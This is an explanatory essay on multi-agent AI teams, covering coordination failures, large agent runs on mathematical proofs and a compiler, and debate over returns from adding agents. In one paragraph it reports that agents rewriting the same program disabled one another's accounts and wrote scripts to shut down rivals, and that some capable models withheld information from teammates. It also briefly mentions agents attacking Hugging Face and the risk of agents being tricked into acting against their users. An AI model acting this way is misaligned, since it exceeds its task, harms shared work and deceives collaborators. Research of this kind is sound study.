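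Finding flaws is also easy to divide up, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic therefore had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, whose parts had to fit together. All the games were bad, whether the prompt let the agents organize themselves, gave them roles or appointed a chief executive. Groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed hundreds of changes that never made it into the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

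This is progress at working together, but without a single agent for comparison, it doesn't show whether the groups did better than one agent would have. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes research in which two programming models working together did worse than one alone.

### How teams fail

In *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues sort the failures of agent teams into 14 kinds in three groups. Some failures come from the specification, as when nobody has told an agent what its job includes. Others come from misalignment between agents, as when a coach agent works from the wrong landing time. The rest are failures of verification, where the team accepts a result that nobody has checked properly. People who applied the taxonomy agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

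Kim and colleagues built on this taxonomy and found that the way a team is arranged changes the mix of errors. With an orchestrator, agents left out established facts at a rate of 8.3 percent, down from a baseline of 16 to 25 percent. But coordination caused errors in 1.8 percent of cases in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones, where agents had to follow two lines of communication.

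Anthropic tested misalignment between agents more directly with a "hidden profile" task, in which groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that each agent held alone, when combined, supported the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, because they relied on what everyone already knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

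Agents can also work against one another. Anthropic had three copies of a model rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were sabotaging them. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to shut down competing programs. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But more capable models don't always cooperate better. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible joint result, compared with 50 percent for the weaker o3-mini, and several capable models withheld information even though sharing it had no downside for them.

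### Coordination as a source of generality

The controlled comparisons mostly suggest that coordination does not make agents more general, in the sense of letting a team handle a wider range of tasks than one of its members could with the same resources. A centralized team nearly doubled the success rate on financial analysis but halved it on PlanCraft, so somebody has to recognise the kind of task and choose a suitable arrangement. In these experiments, the researchers set the arrangement. A general system would have to choose for itself, including when to use only one agent, and its ability to choose well would come largely from the model.

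Teams could still be useful as models improve, despite the fading benefit. The threshold depends on how a model does at a particular task, and even the strongest model will fail more often than not on some harder tasks. But a low score doesn't guarantee that a team will help, as Terminal-Bench shows. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's results suggest that later models coordinate better.

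Most of these teams also consisted of copies of one model, so they don't test Liao and colleagues' theorem about specialists with separate weights. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams with only the stronger model, and decentralized ones scored 2.0 points higher. But the mixed teams used general-purpose models, not specialists trained on separate tasks.

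Coordination has its clearest advantage when no single agent can have all the information. Suppose three agents each hold a 0 or a 1, and the question is whether the total is odd. One or two of them can only guess, but all three can work out the answer by sharing what they have. Something similar happens when the relevant documents are too long for one context window, or when a hospital and an insurer may not open their files to each other. A team can then answer questions that no member could answer alone, because it has access to more information, even if its members are no better at reasoning about it.

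## What very large teams of agents have achieved

Most controlled comparisons of one agent with several involve only a handful of agents. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put as many as 10,000 agents on a single job, and some of these teams did things no AI system had done before. The companies mostly wanted a result, so they seldom ran a single agent for comparison. In each case, it is still unclear whether one agent with the same total computing power would have succeeded.

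### Training among other agents

Developers originally trained reasoning models to work alone. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who previously worked on the Diplomacy program Cicero, says that messages from other agents distracted these models and that they seemed to prefer working alone. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Brown says OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments that contain other agents. The models get tools for messaging one another, and the training encourages them to reach goals together.

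Brown has given few details, but the kind of training that can teach an agent to check for a coach seat could also teach agents to cooperate. If the agents booking the flight and the coach earn a reward only when the traveller arrives on time, training should make the flight agent more likely to pass on the exact landing time.

At its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI still presented multi-agent AI as a strict architecture with a formal hierarchy. Brown thought the field's methods needed too much human guidance and would not scale. The newer agents form their own structures to suit the task. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that attacked the model host Hugging Face formed teams and divided up the work without being told to.

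This weakens La Malfa and colleagues' criticism that cooperation in agent teams is scripted. If agents can decide who does what, some of the coordination has moved from the harness into the model's weights, as planning did earlier. Anthropic's experiment with fantasy games is consistent with this. Prescribed roles and an appointed chief executive made little difference to how well the agents coordinated, but using a newer model made a large difference.

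It is less certain that training among other agents caused the change. Brown mainly credits the models becoming more general and powerful, and OpenAI has not released a comparison between two otherwise similar models, one trained alone and one trained with other agents. Working well with copies of itself is also easier for an agent than working with unfamiliar agents. Understanding AI asks whether agents trained to collaborate could be tricked into working against their own users when they meet other companies' agents.

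### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, treating them as continuous rather than as individual molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for determining whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite. The hard part was keeping the outside force on the fluid smooth while the speed grew without limit.

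The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had begun training on August 28. On September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Clay problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message other agents in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

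One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, showed that such a fluid can reach unlimited speed even with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers hadn't expected this. They moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the rest. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

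A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce a version that a computer could check. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

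The agents did the mathematics, but people did part of an orchestrator's job by choosing which problem deserved more agents, keeping the groups on different approaches, and deciding when to share ideas.

The strategy also came from human mathematicians. Quanta Magazine traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, which they called layers, into one flow that reaches unlimited speed. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so their result did not meet the conditions for the prize. The remaining step was to build a similar sequence with a smooth combined force.

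Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but took part in his spare time, had been working on that step with the same strategy, using several companies' models. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster objected that OpenAI had started after hearing rumours of the pair's work and had used an approach that almost nobody else was following. He also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work the pair had done with OpenAI's models.

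OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and it recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The dispute affects how much of the discovery can be credited to the team, because a hint about which approach works would have saved a great deal of searching. The rumour also helped, because it prompted OpenAI to start.

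Nobody has tested whether a single agent or a smaller team could have solved the problem. Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not checked because such runs are expensive. Brown nevertheless gave the model most of the credit: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." Brown has been the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work and has little reason to play it down, although OpenAI does have a reason to advertise its new model. The percentage is also hard to interpret because the model and the team may have depended on each other, as the newer model and the elaborate harness did in the two-way test. If so, the credit can't be divided between them.

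Buckmaster and Alpöge's work is a partial comparison. They had worked with language models for about a year, and Scientific American reports that progress was slow until they reached the Euler result in August. Two people and a few models could therefore get close to what thousands of agents achieved, but they took much longer and had not yet solved the full problem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, proved twice in Lean

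Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out as obvious. Agents did this twice in 2026. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a grant to formalize the theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result but a lot about what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

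The first run took dozens of Claude agents 11 days in August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof depends on. Agents use the graph to find unproved statements that are ready to work on. Each proof has its own file, so the agents don't overwrite one another's work.

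This is close to what critics with a background in classical research had asked for. Like Hearsay-II's blackboard, the graph is a shared store that shows which work can go ahead. It also records dependencies explicitly, as a classical joint plan did. Dignum and Dignum complained that today's teams usually do not do this. The same kind of agent failed without this structure and succeeded with it, which is good evidence that the older ideas still matter.

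Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents also checked one another's work. Other agents usually examined a statement before any agent tried to prove it, and they caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument about the denominators of certain series. The second agent worked through an example, agreed, and dropped its planned approach. People wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem, though Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

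In the second run, 1,000 agents reproduced the result without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. Martin and colleagues made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers (*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). They told the lead to divide up the problem and the helpers to expect work from the lead. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine had reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents could claim tasks and exchange notes through a shared database. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

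| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me and occasional human direction | Lead agent and shared database |

A Russian news report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how the team organised itself. Within ten minutes the lead had set up five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The lead first assigned each part of the proof to a group of 16 or 17 agents. After 27 minutes the agents had proved three of the 60 statements on their list. The lead then put aside 47 that the helpers considered too hard for the time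 allowed, and moved nearly everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes.

When the team returned to the hard statements, the helpers gradually began to create subtasks and claim them without waiting for the lead. The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof depends on. One agent had estimated the chance of finishing it at less than 1 percent. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to the theorem, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They proved it after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

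The second run was about nine times as fast and used a third of the tokens, but the number of agents wasn't the only difference. The model was newer, and Martin and colleagues gave the agents much more to start with: the final theorem, 59 intermediate statements to aim for, the definitions those statements use, and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. Writing correct definitions and choosing useful intermediate statements is a large part of formalization, so the head start may explain much of the saving in tokens. The runs provide stronger evidence about organisation, because the first team needed a specialised platform to track its work, whereas the second used a general-purpose database and a structure that the lead and helpers largely worked out themselves.

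Neither run included a comparison with a single agent given the same total amount of computing. One agent might well succeed, because it could save each lemma that Lean had checked and continue from there after its context window filled up. But at the speed of the second run, it would need more than three years.

### Sixteen agents build a C compiler

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took two weeks to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can compile Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor. The agents produced 140 million output tokens, and the project cost just under $20,000.

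This team had no orchestrator, and its members sent no messages. Each agent chose a task, usually the next most obvious problem, and claimed it by saving a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that managed the folder made the second choose another. After doing the work, the agent merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file.

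Carlini put most of his effort into the tests the agents used to check their progress. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's work, which made them no more useful than a single agent.

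Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, to divide the task. In each trial, GCC compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the smaller set of files. This let different agents look for different bugs. The agents could divide work that already came in separate pieces, but a person had to find a way to break up this task. Several months later, the agents in the second Fermat run showed that they could break up such work themselves.

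The compiler also had serious gaps. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its assembler and linker, which produce the final program, were still faulty. Even with every optimization turned on, the programs it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did with optimization turned off. New features often broke existing ones, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

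A single agent would be more likely to do as well here than in any of the other cases. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, each of which began with no memory of the others and relied on files left by earlier sessions. One agent could have run the same sessions in sequence for about the same price and with no conflicting changes to merge, though it would have needed roughly seven months. Carlini doesn't report trying this.

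### Thousands of agents and a mouse brain

IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a brain-cell study that OpenAI carried out with the company PerturbAI and the Scripps Research institute. The study's data recorded how cells across the mouse brain changed when researchers disrupted particular genes. Each of several thousand agents took one gene, analysed the affected cells, and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The researchers then combined the agents' reports into a single atlas. The study also included a single agent for comparison.

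The analysis took 32 minutes, while the researchers thought people would need months or even a year. Among other leads, the agents found that disrupting DCTN1, a gene linked to neurodegenerative disease, increased the activity of some genes involved in making cholesterol. They connected this with earlier work on faulty cholesterol transport. The researchers present such connections as hypotheses that laboratory experiments still have to test.

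Biologists then compared 20 pairs of reports, one by the distributed agents and one by a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the distributed agents' report in 75 percent of their judgments and the single agent's in 16.7 percent, and called the rest a tie. In the largest test, the distributed agents cited more than 700 papers and the single agent cited 11.

That last difference makes the 75 percent hard to interpret. A single agent that cites 11 papers has probably done far less reading, so the biologists may have preferred the team's work because more computing went into it. A fairer comparison would have one agent work through the genes in turn, saving a report on each, until it had used as much computing as the whole team. Nobody has reported such a test. There is little reason to expect the single agent to do worse, because each gene was largely a separate job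 that required little coordination.

### Speed and problem-solving power

The next table shows how long one agent would take to do the same amount of work at the same speed, calculated by multiplying the number of agents by the length of each run. The figures are rough because some agents may have been idle for part of a run.

| Job | Agents | Time taken | Time for one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 100 years |
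| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | 50 hours | 7 months |
| Fermat, first run | Dozens | 11 days | Roughly 1 to 3 years |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 3.3 years |
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 7 months |
| Mouse brain | Thousands | 32 minutes | At least 6 weeks |

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that adding more agents can solve many problems faster but does much less to make harder problems solvable. Naam also argues that the number of agents on a job doesn't show how much each one contributed. Naam is partly replying to Dario Amodei's picture of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of AI minds work in parallel.

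Naam sorts the possible returns from extra agents by how quickly they fade. If output grows in proportion to *N*^*λ*, where *N* is the number of agents, the exponent *λ* makes an enormous difference:

| *λ* | Increase in agents needed to double output | Output of 10,000 agents compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 6.3 times |
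| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2.5 times |

Logarithmic returns are worse still. Each tenfold increase in agents adds a fixed amount, such as five points on a test, so going from one agent to 10,000 adds only 20 points. In the worst case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams suggests that their gains on harder problems follow one of these two patterns. By contrast, Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper on self-improving AI that doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of almost 1.4.

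One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, which fits an exponent of about 0.1. This is weak evidence about teams because it counts tokens rather than agents, and many of the extra tokens may have been used for work other than experiments.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 bear more directly on Naam's argument, and the results match what it predicts. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and that larger teams added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

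Part of the reason may be that copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, more than half wrote either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. OpenAI's researchers may have had this problem in mind when they pushed their groups towards different approaches to Navier–Stokes. Large numbers of agents can also overload the systems they share. In another experiment, agents competing for limited computing capacity sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

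Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated *λ* for the speed of teams running GPT-5.6 Sol at between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as economists find for people. If that range also held for the Navier–Stokes team, its 10,000 agents worked only 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would then have needed between one and about six years, far less than the hundred years of computing the team used, and 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days. This calculation supports Brown's view that the model deserves most of the credit, but it uses an estimate for a different model and assumes that one agent could have finished eventually.

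The best evidence against Naam's view comes from a September 2026 paper by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task only a team succeeded. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Formalizing a proof in Lean is that kind of task, so teams might have an advantage there. But the paper covers only a few examples, and nobody has repeated the comparison on a problem as hard as Navier–Stokes.

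Even if teams provide only speed, people may attempt a job that takes a few days when they wouldn't attempt it if it took several years. Speed matters particularly in AI research, where faster experiments could lead to a better model sooner. Brown does not expect teams of agents to make that research 100 times as fast any time soon, but has not ruled out three times as fast.
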